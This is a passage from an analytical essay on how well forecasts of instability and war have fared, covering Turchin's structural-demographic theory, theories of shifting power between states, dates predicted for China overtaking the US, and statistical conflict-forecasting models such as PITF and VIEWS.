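Turchin's separate 50-year cycle of American violence also pointed to a peak around 2020. Someone could have made the same forecast by adding 50 to 1970, without knowing anything about wages or elites. The blog Overcoming Bias treated the cycle as the main evidence at the time and concluded that it "mildly" raised the expectation of instability. It also noted that a longer wave in Turchin's data suggested an American peak around 2040.

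Turchin and Korotayev give three reasons for leaving the 50-year cycle out of their assessment. First, structural pressures exist in every state, whereas Chinese history shows no such cycle. Second, the 2010 forecast used the simpler model, and adding the cycle afterwards would contaminate the test. Third, including the cycle would only have increased the unrest they expected. The second reason is good, but in giving the third they concede that the cycle predicted the same rise. In the calculation above, if the cycle had already made a rise 70% likely, the successful forecast would raise our confidence in structural-demographic theory from 10% to only 12.5%.

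They also object to counting the years since the last outbreak. In their view, peaceful periods of 25 to 50 years are common and have always ended in the cases studied in detail, but the intervals are irregular, so a forecaster should measure the pressures instead. This is persuasive as a research method, but the theory would have stronger support if the index and the cycle had given different forecasts for the 2010s and the index had been right.

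Descriptions of the forecast have also shifted. The letter concerned the whole decade, and Turchin and Korotayev stress that it named no particular year. In TIME, Chan (2020) reported that it predicted major upheaval beginning around 2020. Orlandi and Turchin (2025), in *A Structural-Demographic Analysis of Japan*, likewise call it a successful forecast of an outbreak in 2020. If the forecast can be credited with both the 2011 and 2020 protests, it had many chances to succeed.

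### About twenty past crises

To support their case beyond a single forecast, Turchin and Korotayev list 21 studies, two of them general overviews. The other 19 cover present-day America and Britain and 17 earlier crises, from the end of the Roman Republic to the Arab Spring in Egypt. They concede that Goldstone's first tests were partly circular, since he had used some of the same data to build the theory, but say that most later studies used new data. They conclude that the theory's predictions are well supported and those of its rivals are not. For example, poverty alone explains neither the start nor the end of Russia's Time of Troubles around 1600.

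This is better evidence than the 2010 forecast because it covers very different societies. But a list of crises cannot show how often the same pressures built up without one. *Crises Averted* (Hoyer and colleagues, 2025) begins to fill this gap with cases in which reform prevented the worst outcomes, including early republican Rome and nineteenth-century England. These cases show that the pressures don't make breakdown inevitable, but theorists could also use them to explain away any predicted breakdown that fails to occur.

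According to Goldstone, Turchin found that the pattern now visible in America had led to revolution, civil war or some other convulsive breakdown in 75% of past cases. A forecaster could use such a rate, but it doesn't specify how soon breakdown follows. It also comes from a database of crises that historians suggested, and historians are more likely to remember the ones that ended badly. *All Crises are Unhappy in their Own Way* (Hoyer, Holder and colleagues, 2024) examined 168 crises in this database and found no typical one. Civil wars, epidemics, reforms and other consequences were uncorrelated with one another, and a society's size, religion or administration did little to predict them, so even a correct forecast of a crisis may reveal little about what will follow.

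### An outside test in Poland

Stachowiak and Pasek (2025), in *Political Stress Index of Poland*, applied Turchin's equations to a country he hadn't modelled. They estimated the size of the elite directly from Polish labour statistics, counting managers, doctors, lawyers, professors and a tenth of the people in several other professions. Turchin's equation gave very different results. When they set the elite at 10% of the population in 1990, the equation reduced it to 2% by 2020. When they matched the equation to their direct estimate for 1998, it gave a negative share by 2020. With data going back to 1950, it put 93% of Poles in the elite in the 1990s.

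Part of this may be a problem of units. Turchin's graph sets the elite's share to 1 for the years 1927–40, so an annual increase of 0.025 is 2.5% of the starting level. Stachowiak and Pasek treat e as a fraction of the population, so the same increase adds 2.5 percentage points a year, and an elite of 10% would include everyone within 36 years. But they are right that the equation has no upper or lower limit and that its results depend heavily on the chosen parameters. Turchin says that μ₀ affects only the height of the curve, but the height determines whether the elite doubled or tripled, which greatly affects the index because elite growth counts twice.

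The index rose sharply between 1970 and 1990 and peaked as the communist regime fell, which Stachowiak and Pasek call "remarkable agreement". But it closely followed the national debt, and the same calculation makes political stress 600 times higher today than in 1950. The mechanism doesn't fit either, because workers in state-owned factories couldn't get rich by starting businesses. Stachowiak and Pasek suggest that the elite variable really measures years of accumulated resentment about pay. This may be a better theory, but they proposed it after seeing the result.

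The index based on real elite data drifted down after 2010, while Polish politics became more polarised and large crowds marched against restrictions on abortion. Stachowiak and Pasek suggest that the index may be suited to civil wars and uprisings rather than protests of this kind. If so, peaceful demonstrations shouldn't count as a success for the American forecast. They also point out that young Poles could emigrate instead of rebelling. After Poland joined the European Union in 2004, the share of emigrants who were in their twenties rose from 20% to more than 40%. A model that treats a large young generation as a source of unrest needs to allow for whether young people can leave.

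### Why many scholars remain unconvinced

Goldstone says that historians naturally suspect any theory that covers medieval Muscovy, Ming China and modern Egypt of being superficial or false. Marxism and other grand theories had held up badly under close examination, and by the 1970s leading historians of the French Revolution, such as François Furet and Keith Baker, attributed it to a change in political culture. To them, an argument based on population sounded like a return to Marx or Malthus. Goldstone replies that his theory includes culture, because ideology shapes who mobilises and what replaces the old regime. He thinks the theory explains dozens of cases better than any alternative, but admits that he is "anything but an objective reviewer".

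The theory's breadth becomes a problem when researchers apply it. They have to decide in each country who belongs to the elite, which posts its members want and how to measure distrust, and they usually make these decisions knowing whether there was a crisis. Someone who didn't know the outcome could make them instead.

*Work on Structural-Demographic Theory*, a list on Turchin's website, includes an October 2026 Le Monde article by Pascal Riché on sociologists' objections to the idea that a surplus of elites explains young people's anger. Turchin used the article to clarify that he opposes restricting access to university. In his formula, too many candidates and too few posts have the same effect, so a large number of frustrated graduates doesn't show that too many people went to university. The next month, in La Vie, Anne Guion compared Turchin's diagnosis of France with the views of historians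 and political scientists.

Goldstone first warned about America in 1991, when he wrote that its elites were behaving like those of early modern states on the way to crisis. He now summarises this as a prediction of inequality, polarisation and a nationalist populist leader. The passages he quotes describe divided elites, underfunded public services and a turn to protectionism, but not such a leader. In them he also called it "certain" that American living standards would decline relative to those of other industrial countries if the decay went unchecked. American income per head has since grown faster than that of France or Japan, although American life expectancy has fallen behind theirs.

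In September 2020, Goldstone and Turchin warned of rising political violence in America, and a few months later a crowd stormed the Capitol. Their warning was better timed than the one in 1991, but it came after a summer of riots and shortly before a bitterly contested election.

### Forecasts that can still fail

In *Why Unrest and Political Violence Is Predicted to Peak in the 2020s* (2016), Turchin named a specific decade for the peak in the United States. That forecast will have failed if political violence is worse in the 2030s. It would be easier to judge if he said now which database and measure should be used to test it.

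In *Empirically Testing and Refining Structural Demographic Theory*, Turchin and Hoyer (2023) write that the theory is "likely to fail in many ways" and that they want to learn from its errors. Turchin set up a stricter kind of test in 2023 for the war in Ukraine. He registered two rival hypotheses, one based on economic power and the other on casualty rates, together with the method for judging them after the war.

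Orlandi and Turchin's study of Japan comes closest to such a test of structural-demographic theory. They construct the index from the 1990s onwards and project it to 2050 under several scenarios that differ in what the government does to relieve the pressures. They plan to check the forecasts after ten years. Turchin was still publishing parts of the analysis in July 2026, including *The Structural-Demographic State of Japan III*, which covers Japanese wages relative to GDP per head.

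Japan is a good test case because it has had little unrest for decades, so a forecast of serious trouble would clearly differ from "no change". But if there are several scenarios, one may fit whatever happens. To prevent this, Orlandi and Turchin would have to state how many riots and demonstrations each scenario implies by 2035, and let someone else decide which scenario the government's policies matched.

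## Can shifts in power between states be forecast?

Goldstone and Turchin look inside a country for the causes of crisis. Other scholars try to forecast how power will shift between countries and whether the shift will lead to war. The two forecasts are separate, because someone can be right that one state will catch up with another but wrong about what both will do then.

In 1958, the political scientist A. F. K. Organski predicted the rise of China, then a poor farming country. According to World Politics Review's *A Second Tour Through the ‘Second World’*, he also predicted that the Soviet Union and the West would ally against China, because China would eventually dwarf Russia in population and output. China did rise, but in 1972 the United States moved closer to China against the Soviet Union, and since 2022 Russia has depended on China more than ever.

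### Four theories of rise and decline

Organski based his forecast on power transition theory, in which the most powerful state and its allies set the rules of international politics and share out the benefits. A state that industrialises later finds "the benefits already allocated" (quoted in P2P Foundation, *A. F. K. Organski's Power Transition Theory*). If that state is dissatisfied, the risk of war rises as its power approaches the leader's. The theory contradicts the older idea that an even balance of power keeps the peace.

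Parity alone doesn't predict war. The United States overtook Britain in the late nineteenth century without fighting it, which power transition theorists explain by arguing that America was broadly satisfied. A forecaster would have to measure dissatisfaction before a war, since anyone can call a state dissatisfied once it has attacked. Kim and Gates (2015), in *Power Transition Theory and the Rise of China*, note that Organski himself was cautious about predicting a war between China and the United States.

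Robert Gilpin's *War and Change in World Politics* (1981) traces war to a mismatch between the distribution of power and the way the international system is governed. The leading state arranges trade, territory and alliances to suit itself. Other states then grow faster, partly by copying its technology, while the cost of defending the arrangement increases. The leader can find new resources or give up commitments, but Gilpin thought a major war had usually resolved the mismatch. The theory identifies a growing strain, much as Collins's principle of overextension does, but doesn't specify how much strain a system can bear.

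George Modelski and William Thompson looked for a regular rhythm in shifts of power. In their long cycles, a global war produces a new leading sea power, whose authority and share of naval strength then decline until the next global war. Modelski dated the start of these wars to about 1494, 1580, 1688, 1792 and 1914. The average interval is 105 years, which would have put the next war in 2019. Using the shortest and longest intervals instead gives a range of 2000 to 2036. Four intervals are a weak basis for any forecast, and nuclear weapons may have changed the pattern. Mandle, in *Modelski's Long Cycle Revisited*, uses the theory more loosely, comparing America's decline with the stage at which Britain was losing its lead.

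Charles Doran's power cycle theory follows each state's share of the total power in the system as it rises, peaks and declines. In *Confronting the Principles of the Power Cycle*, Doran argues that the dangerous moments are four "critical points" where the trend changes: the low point from which a state starts to rise, the point where its rise begins to slow, the peak, and the point where its decline begins to slow. He thinks war becomes likely when several great powers pass such points at about the same time.

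### How long does catching up take?

Suppose a challenger's economy is 60% the size of its rival's, and the rival grows by 2% a year. If the challenger grows at an annual rate g, it catches up after ln(1/0.6) / ln((1 + g)/1.02) years.

| Challenger's yearly growth | Years to catch up |
| --- | --- |
| 5% | 18 |
| 4% | 26 |
| 3% | 52 |
| 2% | never |

A forecaster who expects 4% growth and gets 3% is wrong by 26 years about when the country will draw level. Few economists would claim to know a country's growth rate over several decades to within one percentage point. It's therefore much easier to forecast that a fast-growing country will gain on a slow-growing one than when it will catch up.

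### Can anyone see a turning point coming?

A state's share of power can peak even if no country's growth rate changes. Take a leader growing at 2% a year, a challenger growing at 3% and a small newcomer growing at 8%:

| Year | Leader | Challenger | Newcomer | Challenger's share of total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50 | 45 | 5 | 45.0% |
| 13 | 65 | 66 | 14 | 45.8% |
| 30 | 91 | 109 | 50 | 43.7% |

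At first the total grows by 2.75% a year, so the challenger gains share. But the newcomer makes up more of the total each year, and by year 13 the total is growing by 3%, as fast as the challenger. After that the challenger loses share, even though it overtook the leader just two years earlier and the newcomer is still only a fifth of the challenger's size.

Doran thinks this is what happened to Germany before 1914. Its output was growing faster than ever, but Russia, starting from a tiny base, was growing faster still, and Germany's share of power peaked about a decade before the war. German leaders had expected their country to keep rising. In Doran's account, the shock of discovering that it wouldn't made them anxious and belligerent. Power transition theorists see the same war as a contest between Germany and Britain for first place.

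Doran argued in 1999 that forecasts fail at turning points because no method identifies them beforehand. Most forecasters extend the recent trend in a straight line, which works until the trend changes. More complicated methods don't solve the problem, because forecasters could draw infinitely many curves and have no good reason to choose one in advance. Doran's main evidence is economists' failure to predict when booms will end. Later work supports Doran's argument. Sinclair (2020), in *Continuities and Discontinuities in Economic Forecasting*, concludes that forecasts of recessions haven't improved even though the methods have changed. Hendry and Clements (2001), in *Economic Forecasting*, treat unanticipated breaks as a major source of forecast failure.

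This argument also applies in part to Doran's own theory. In the example above, anyone who knew the three growth rates could calculate the peak 13 years ahead. Real growth rates change, so the theory can explain why a rising state's share will eventually peak but not predict when. It is still of some use as a reminder that a country whose output is growing fast is not necessarily gaining share.

The theory's claim that leaders notice a turning point soon after it happens is harder to defend. In the example, the challenger's share rises by less than one percentage point in 13 years, and an ordinary error in the statistics could hide the peak. Doran cites Henry Kissinger's 1963 remark that "the age of the superpowers is now drawing to a close" as evidence that statesmen sense such moments. But Doran dates the peak of American power to 1965–70, after the remark, and the superpowers' rivalry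 lasted until the Soviet collapse.

Even researchers looking back have trouble finding the points. When Doran recalculated 12 disputed ones with a better method, nine moved by seven years or less, but three for Russia and the United States changed substantially because of new data. Historians also disagree about whether Germany was still rising in 1914. A. J. P. Taylor and Paul Kennedy thought that a few more years of peace would have made it the master of Europe. A minister in 1910, without all the production figures that scholars now have, could hardly have been sure.

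Doran reports that critical points are linked to major wars whether or not one state is overtaking another, while overtaking is linked to war only when a critical point also occurs. Henk Houweling and Jan Siccama, who had tested power transition theory with Doran's data, disputed this. The sample is so small that correcting one miscounted case in their study lowered a measure of association from 0.75 to 0.66.

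Doran also claims the theory can predict that a state will attack whichever state is taking its share of power. Germany did declare war on Russia first in 1914, but it sent most of its army through Belgium into France. Doran could reply that Germany's steel industry had stopped gaining on France's as well, but the prediction is less impressive if it allows two targets.

### When a foreseen shift causes the war

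In Doran's theory, war comes from a change that leaders didn't expect. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows how a change that everyone expects can also cause war. Because war destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over, there is always some peaceful division that both would prefer. Powell asks why they don't agree on it, even when neither has secrets from the other.

Suppose war would destroy 10% of the value of whatever two states are dividing. The declining state would have a 70% chance of winning a war this year, but only 40% from next year on. If it fights now, it can expect 0.7 × 0.9, or 63% of the original value. If it waits, the rising state could expect 0.6 × 0.9, or 54%, from a war and won't accept less. That leaves the declining state with 46%.

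The rising state could offer to let its rival keep 65% permanently. Both would then do better than by fighting now, with the rising state getting 35% instead of the 27% it could expect from war. But next year it could get 54%, so it would break the promise. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, from Political Violence at a Glance, explains that both sides know such a guarantee will be worthless once the rising state is dominant. So the declining state attacks while it still has the advantage.

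Let Δ be the change in the chance of winning and d the fraction that war destroys. If both states care enough about the future, the declining one prefers to fight when

Δ(1 − d) > d.

In the example, 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, which is well above 0.1. The speed of the shift matters as well as its size. If the same shift takes place evenly over ten years, and both sides value each year's benefits 5% less than the previous year's, they can avoid war. The declining state can keep most of the benefits while it is still strong, which makes up for what it will lose later.

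Powell shows that the same problem can arise when attacking first brings a large advantage, or when the disputed land is a source of military strength. Giving up a mountain pass, for example, may make it impossible to resist the next demand.

An accurate forecast of a shift in power can help cause a war, because a declining state that didn't foresee the shift would have no reason to attack. The war can then prevent the shift. In the spring of 1914, Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the German general staff, warned that Russia would finish rearming within two or three years and favoured fighting before then. Germany went to war that August, and by 1917 Russia was in revolution. The forecast of Russian strength may have been correct for a Europe at peace, but the war made it impossible to check.

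Powell's and Doran's theories could both be true of 1914, since German leaders may have been afraid of what Russia would become and also shocked that their own country's rise had stopped. To compare the theories, historians could check whether the leaders mostly expressed fear or shock in their private papers, though Moltke's warning looks more like fear.

Powell's mechanism probably applies to few shifts in wealth. Monteiro and Debs (2018) point out in *An Economic Theory of War* that economic shifts large and fast enough for it to apply are exceedingly rare. A weapons programme can change the balance much faster, and Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 to stop Iraq from building a nuclear bomb. On this argument, a country has little reason to attack a rival that gains on it by two percentage points a year for decades, unless it also expects a sudden military change.

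### Forecasts about Japan, America and the world after 1990

Organski's prediction about China was impressive for 1958, because the country was poor and he still reasoned that industrialisation would turn its large population into power. However, he didn't give a date, and the same reasoning applied equally to India, whose economy is still about a fifth the size of China's.

Extending a trend worked less well for Japan. In *The Emerging Japanese Superstate* (1970), the futurist Herman Kahn expected Japanese output to rival America's by about 2000. This looked plausible in 1995, when Japan's economy was more than 70% the size of America's in dollars, but by 2024 the figure was about 14%. George Friedman and Meredith LeBard were even further off about the consequences of Japan's growth. In *The Coming War with Japan* (1991), they argued that Japan and the United States would fight again within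 a generation, but the two countries are still allies.

In 1991 Doran argued that China's small but fast-growing economy would force Japan's share of power to peak, as Russia's had forced Germany's. He thought turning points were unpredictable, yet he was forecasting one, though he gave a cause but no date. Japan's share did soon peak, but largely because its own growth collapsed after a property and stock market crash. Doran's mechanism can reduce a state's share even while that state is growing strongly, so the result supports his conclusion more than his reason for it.

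Paul Kennedy's *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers* (1987) warned that America's military commitments were outgrowing its economy. Kennedy forecast relative economic decline, and suggested that America's natural share of world wealth and power was perhaps 16–18%. Many readers concluded that he was wrong when the Soviet Union, America's main rival, broke up in 1991, but the breakup did not settle whether America's share would fall. America still produces about a quarter of the world's output at market exchange rates, but about 15% after adjusting for differences in prices between countries. Kennedy was therefore wrong by the first measure and nearly right by the second, and he would have had to choose between them in 1987.

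Realists explain world politics mainly by the distribution of power. In 1993, soon after the Cold War ended, the leading realist Kenneth Waltz expected that Germany and Japan would become great powers again, probably with nuclear weapons, and that NATO would not last many more years. Neither country has built a nuclear weapon, and NATO has grown from 16 members to 32.

John Mearsheimer argued in 1990 that Europe would become more prone to crises and wars if both superpowers withdrew their armies from its centre. Soviet troops left but American troops stayed, so the condition was only half met. Wars followed in Yugoslavia and later in Ukraine. The large western European states have not fought each other, though Mearsheimer had thought such a war a serious possibility.

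Mearsheimer's prediction about China has done better so far. *Can China Rise Peacefully?*, published in The National Interest, predicts that if China keeps growing rapidly, the United States will face a potential peer competitor and great-power politics will return in full. At the time, many American officials hoped that trade would make China a cooperative partner. Instead, the United States imposed heavy tariffs on Chinese goods from 2018 and restricted sales of advanced chips from 2022. But Mearsheimer was describing a future in which the two countries have roughly comparable economic and military power, so his more alarming claim, that war between them would then be a real danger, hasn't been tested yet.

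### When will China overtake the United States?

In 2011, the economist Arvind Subramanian forecast a "near-unipolar world dominated by China" by 2030, according to *So what about a power shift*. Most forecasters have made the narrower prediction that China's economy will become larger than America's in dollars at market exchange rates. Their dates have moved a long way:

| Forecaster | Earlier date | Revised date |
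| --- | --- | --- |
| Centre for Economics and Business Research (CEBR) | 2033 | 2028, and later 2036 |
| Oxford Economics | 2030 | 2029 |
| Goldman Sachs | 2027 | about 2035 |
| A forecast published by FXStreet | 2032 | 2042 |

In December 2020 the CEBR, a British think tank, forecast that China's economy would overtake America's by 2028, five years earlier than it had previously predicted. It changed the date because China had recovered from the pandemic faster than the United States (DW, *Chinese economy to overtake US by 2028*, 2020). The CEBR expected China to grow by 5.7% a year until 2025 and then by 4.5%, and the United States by 1.9% a year from 2022 to 2024 and then by 1.6% (Fortune, 2021). The American economy actually grew by about 2.7% a year from 2022 to 2024. The CEBR had assumed that much of a temporary difference between the two recoveries would last.

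Goldman Sachs pushed back its forecast of when China's GDP will surpass that of the US to around 2035, according to Ji's *China GDP to surpass US around 2035, years later than previously expected*. FXStreet's *China’s rise to the world’s largest economy is delayed* (2024) attributes the ten-year delay in its own forecast to a short-lived recovery after China lifted its Covid restrictions, a weaker currency, worse relations with other countries and deeper economic imbalances. The forecasters had described themselves as already pessimistic about China. Action Forex adds that the American economy's unexpected strength contributed to the delay.

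Cebr deserves credit for publishing a chart of the dates it had predicted over ten years of forecasts. Few forecasters publish such charts, which let readers judge how much confidence to put in the latest date.

Lenz's *When will China's GDP overtake the US?* puts US GDP in 2026 at about $31.8 trillion and China's at about $20.7 trillion, or 65% as much. It reports that Goldman Sachs, Citi and the CEBR now expect China to overtake the US in 2035 or 2036, and that no major institution expects this by 2030. Improve the News' *Will the Chinese GDP overtake the US and if so by when* cites S&P Global's projection of 2046 if China grows by 4% a year, and a Japanese research centre's view that overtaking will be difficult even after 2036 because China's workforce is shrinking.

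To overtake America's economy even by the mid-2030s, China would need more than its current advantage in growth. According to Lenz's *How big is the GDP gap between the US and China?*, the International Monetary Fund forecasts Chinese growth of 4.5% in 2026 and the World Bank 4.4%. In *Forecasts for the world's biggest economies in 2026*, Goldman Sachs expects America to grow by 2.8%, while the average forecast among economists is 2.2%. If China grew by 4.5% every year, it would overtake America in about 2052 with American growth of 2.8%, or around 2045 with American growth of 2.2%. To overtake by 2035, China would have to gain about 5% a year on America in dollar terms. Much of that would have to come from a stronger Chinese currency or from prices rising faster in China than in America, but lately Chinese prices have risen more slowly.

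Forecasters still revise their figures both up and down. In November 2025, Goldman Sachs' *China’s Economy is Forecast to Grow Faster Than Expected in 2026* (2025) raised its forecasts of Chinese growth for 2026 and 2027 because of surprisingly strong exports and plans for advanced manufacturing. But a higher forecast for China does little to bring forward the date when its economy would overtake America's if the same forecaster also expects more growth in America.

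The choice of measure matters even more than the growth rate. Adjusted for differences in prices, China's economy overtook America's about ten years ago. Market exchange rates are a better guide to what a country can buy abroad, while price-adjusted figures are a better guide to how many soldiers and ships it can pay for at home. A power transition theorist who expects danger near parity could therefore place it in the 2010s, the 2030s or the 2050s. The theorist should choose a measure before seeing which decade turns out to be dangerous.

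Choi applies long cycle and power transition theories to China, and expects it to have the largest economy but sees considerable barriers to global leadership. Choi also thinks China's rise could cause significant instability even if it never becomes the leader.

China's share of world output may already have peaked. At market exchange rates, it fell from about 18% in 2021 to about 17% in 2024. This could be the sort of turning point Doran describes, or the temporary result of a weak currency and a property slump. Japan's share began to fall in the mid-1990s, and for several years many economists still expected it to recover.

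## How well do statistical models forecast instability and war?

Collins, Turchin and Organski each made only a few forecasts, so luck is hard to rule out. Statistical modellers make forecasts for every country in the world each year or each month, which gives them enough cases to count misses and false alarms as well as hits. According to the United States Institute of Peace (USIP), intelligence agencies relied on experts' judgment for most of the period after the Second World War, and became interested in quantitative models because the experts had failed to predict major events.

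### A model with four variables

The best-known model comes from the CIA's Political Instability Task Force. In 2010, Goldstone, Bates and colleagues, in *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability*, described how they built it. (This is the same Jack Goldstone who developed structural-demographic theory.) They studied countries with more than 500,000 people from 1955 to 2003 and counted three kinds of event as instability:

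- civil wars that killed at least 1,000 people in total and 100 a year
- adverse regime changes, mostly large shifts from democracy towards authoritarian rule, but also radical revolutions and the collapse of central government
- campaigns by a state to destroy an ethnic or political group

Goldstone and colleagues found 141 episodes of instability in about 7,500 country-years, or roughly three a year worldwide. They did not count peaceful transitions to democracy, such as Poland's in 1989.

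Because onsets are so rare, Goldstone and colleagues borrowed a method from medical research on rare diseases, which often compares each patient with several similar healthy people. They compared each country where instability began with three randomly chosen stable countries from the same region. If a civil war began somewhere in sub-Saharan Africa in 1969, for example, they compared that country's situation in 1967 with the situation that year in three countries in the region that stayed stable from 1965 to 1971. The two-year gap allows the model to forecast instability two years ahead. Matching by region and year keeps the model from relying simply on the fact that Africa had more wars than Europe.

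They tried a large number of variables and kept four:

| Variable | Comparison | Odds of instability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Regime type | Partial democracy with factionalism, compared with full autocracy | 37 times as high |
| Conflict nearby | Armed conflict in at least four neighbouring countries, compared with fewer | 22 times as high |
| Infant mortality | A country at the 75th percentile, compared with one at the 25th | 6.6 times as high |
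| Discrimination | Severe state discrimination against a minority, compared with none | 1.9 times as high |

The first two figures are very uncertain, with ranges of 14 to 101 for regime type and 3 to 142 for conflict nearby. But regime type was clearly the most useful of the four variables. A partial democracy chooses its leaders in competitive elections, but either the elections aren't fully free and fair or political participation isn't fully open. Factionalism means that polarised blocs refuse to compromise, as in Thailand before the 2006 coup. Full democracies and full autocracies were much safer.

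This partly supports Goldstone's theory, since factionalism closely resembles a divided elite. However, public debt, inflation, inequality, demography, ethnic diversity and oil exports were not significant once the four variables were in the model. This suggests that debt and a large young generation, both part of Turchin's stress index, are of little use for forecasts two years ahead. They might still matter over a longer period, for instance by making a country's politics more factional.

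### What does 80% accuracy mean?

The model ranks countries by risk, and the forecaster chooses how high a country must rank to be flagged. Goldstone and colleagues set this threshold so that the model was about equally accurate for onsets of instability and stable cases. It correctly classified 80% of the onsets and 82% of the stable cases.

Suppose there are 160 countries and instability begins in three of them each year. A model that predicts 80% of onsets will predict 2.4 a year on average. If it also correctly classifies 80% of the other 157 countries as stable, it will raise about 31 false alarms a year. That makes about 34 alarms a year, of which only about one in 14 is correct.

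Goldstone and colleagues got almost the same ratio when they tested the model on later data. They asked how well an analyst could have used it from 1994 onwards. For each year from 1995 to 2004, they estimated the weight of each variable from earlier data only and then ranked every country that wasn't already in crisis. These are the results if the analyst had raised an alarm for the riskiest fifth of countries:

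| | Instability began | Country stayed stable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alarm | 18 | 233 |
| No alarm | 3 | 992 |

The model predicted 18 of the 21 onsets of instability, or 86%, but only 7% of its alarms were correct. Without an alarm, the chance of instability was 0.3%, so a country with an alarm was about 24 times as likely to become unstable as one without. An alarm can help a foreign ministry decide which countries to watch, but it would be a poor reason to send troops.

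The test was a little less strict than it sounds, because the researchers chose the four variables using data up to 2003. An analyst in 1994 wouldn't have known which four to pick. Four of the 21 onsets were missing from that data, and the model identified three of them. Because there were only 21 onsets, the model's true success rate could plausibly have been anywhere from 64% to 97%.

In the article's matched sample, instability followed in 87% of the cases that the model placed in the top tenth for risk. That rate doesn't apply to real country-years, because the researchers built the sample so that a quarter of its cases were onsets, compared with fewer than 2% of real country-years. In the test on 1995–2004, the top tenth contained about 125 country-years and 14 onsets, a rate of about 11%.

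A country with an 11% annual risk of instability has a 45% chance of experiencing it within five years and a 70% chance within ten. This matches the article's own estimates for countries that enter the top tenth, which are almost half within five years and nearly 70% within ten. The model is therefore fairly good at identifying countries where instability will begin in the next decade, but not at predicting the year. Its accuracy also depends little on how far ahead it forecasts, falling only to 75% with four years' notice and improving slightly with one. Infant mortality and regime type usually change slowly, so they give little sign that a crisis is getting close.

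The same test covers democratic decline. Nine of the 21 onsets were regime changes without a civil war, including the one in Belarus that began in 1995, soon after Alexander Lukashenko came to power. Since the model missed only three of the 21, it must have predicted at least six of these nine. The test is much less informative about coups, because a coup against a democracy usually counts as an adverse regime change, but a coup that replaces one general with another usually doesn't.

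### Did the model stay accurate?

Drew Bowlsby, Erica Chenoweth, Cullen Hendrix and Jonathan Moyer re-examined the model in 2020 and found that it had become significantly less accurate after the original test period, according to PoliSciData's *Political Instability Prediction Model's Accuracy Declined After 2004*. The Arab uprisings account for only part of this decline. Models of nonviolent uprisings and armed conflict similarly lost accuracy, and Bowlsby and colleagues concluded that the causes of instability change over time.

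The Arab uprisings reveal a weakness in the model. It treated full autocracy as the safest type of regime, yet Libya and Syria were both repressive dictatorships when their civil wars began in 2011. This illustrates MacIntyre's point that nobody can say precisely where social generalisations stop holding.

Some decline was likely even if the causes of instability hadn't changed, because the researchers had chosen variables that worked well for the years up to 2003. Either way, a forecaster who used the model in 2010 expecting it to predict 86% of onsets would have been too confident.

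### Forecasting deaths month by month

The Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System (VIEWS), run by the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) and Uppsala University, makes much more detailed forecasts. Every month it forecasts how many people will die in state-based armed conflict, meaning fighting in which at least one side is a government. The forecasts extend up to 36 months ahead and cover each country and, in Africa and the Middle East, each cell of a grid. A cell is half a degree of latitude by half a degree of longitude, or about 55 by 55 kilometres at the equator. Researchers compare the forecasts with death counts from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program.

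PRIO's *VIEWS-PIN* (2026) reports that the British, German and Canadian governments use the team's forecasts, but that the team rarely learns how. This makes it nearly impossible to know whether a warning has ever prevented violence. The team publishes its forecasts, so their accuracy is easy to check. Anyone can score the forecasts of battle deaths in 2026, for example, once the year's data are complete.

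### Why "no change" is hard to beat

In its first prediction competition, VIEWS asked researchers to forecast how the number of deaths in African conflicts would change between October 2020 and March 2021. Hegre, Vesco and colleagues (2025), in *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge*, report that most models did worse on common measures than a benchmark that always predicted "no change". Complex models that used large amounts of data did best among the entries, but even very sophisticated ones tended to be wrong about outbreaks in previously peaceful places.

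One reason is that identifying a risk does little to improve a forecaster's score on the usual measures of error. Suppose ten peaceful countries each have a 10% chance next month of fighting that would kill 100 people. A forecaster who knows this predicts the average, ten deaths, for each country. If fighting breaks out in one of them, the forecast is off by 90 deaths there and by ten in each of the other nine, for an average error of 18. Someone who knows nothing and predicts zero everywhere has an average error of only ten. If we square the errors before averaging them, the informed forecaster does better, but only by 10% (900 against 1,000).

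So the models may still have learned something about risk, but the success of "no change" suggests that a single number is a bad way to express it.

### The 2023/24 challenge

For the next competition, the organisers asked teams to forecast a range of possible death tolls for each place and month, with probabilities. PRIO explains that officials should know about a small chance of 1,000 deaths as well as the expected average of ten. According to PRIO (2024), 13 teams submitted 23 models. They had data up to April 2024 and forecast each month from July 2024 to June 2025. The organisers published these forecasts as that period began. The teams also produced forecasts for 2018 to 2023, using only data from before each year.

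The data are mostly zeros. There were no deaths in 87% of country-months (one country for one month) and 99% of grid-cell months.

The main score was the continuous ranked probability score, which does for numbers roughly what the Brier score does for yes-or-no events. Lower scores are better. If a forecast is a single number, the score is its distance from the true number. Otherwise, the score depends on how much probability the forecaster gave to outcomes far from the truth. A confident forecast scores well if it is right but very badly if it is wrong, as an example from Hegre and colleagues shows. One forecast gives a 90% chance of no deaths and a 10% chance of 101, and another gives a 50% chance of no deaths and a 50% chance of 120. If nobody dies, the first scores 1 and the second 30. If 101 people die, the first scores 82 and the second still scores 30.

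The organisers compared the entries with very simple benchmarks. These are the benchmarks' average scores for countries:

| Benchmark | 2018–2023 | 2022 only | 2023 only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No deaths anywhere | 57 | 121 | 54 |
| The last known month repeats itself | 158 | 131 | 679 |
| Each of the last 12 months is equally likely to repeat itself | 49 | 124 | 50 |
| Random months from anywhere in the world over the last 20 years | 56 | 120 | 53 |

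The score of 679 probably comes mostly from the war in Ethiopia's Tigray region. The fighting there was extremely deadly in October 2022, the last known month for the 2023 forecasts, and the two sides signed a truce at the start of November. The benchmark based on 12 months did much better in 2023 because it also included quieter months. It was the best overall, but in 2022, the year of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, it did slightly worse than predicting no deaths anywhere.

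The organisers call this benchmark "conflictology", and it requires almost no work. If a country had eight months without deaths and four months with 30 deaths each, the forecast for each month of the coming year is a one-in-three chance of 30 deaths. *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (2025) explains that the forecasts for all of 2018 used the deaths recorded between November 2016 and October 2017.

In February 2025, PRIO announced that conflictology, a simple forecast made from a list of the previous year's deaths, was ahead of every team in the challenge for both countries and grid cells. A model by Randahl and Vegelius, based on how conflicts move between different states, and a Bayesian model by Brandt were close behind at the country level.

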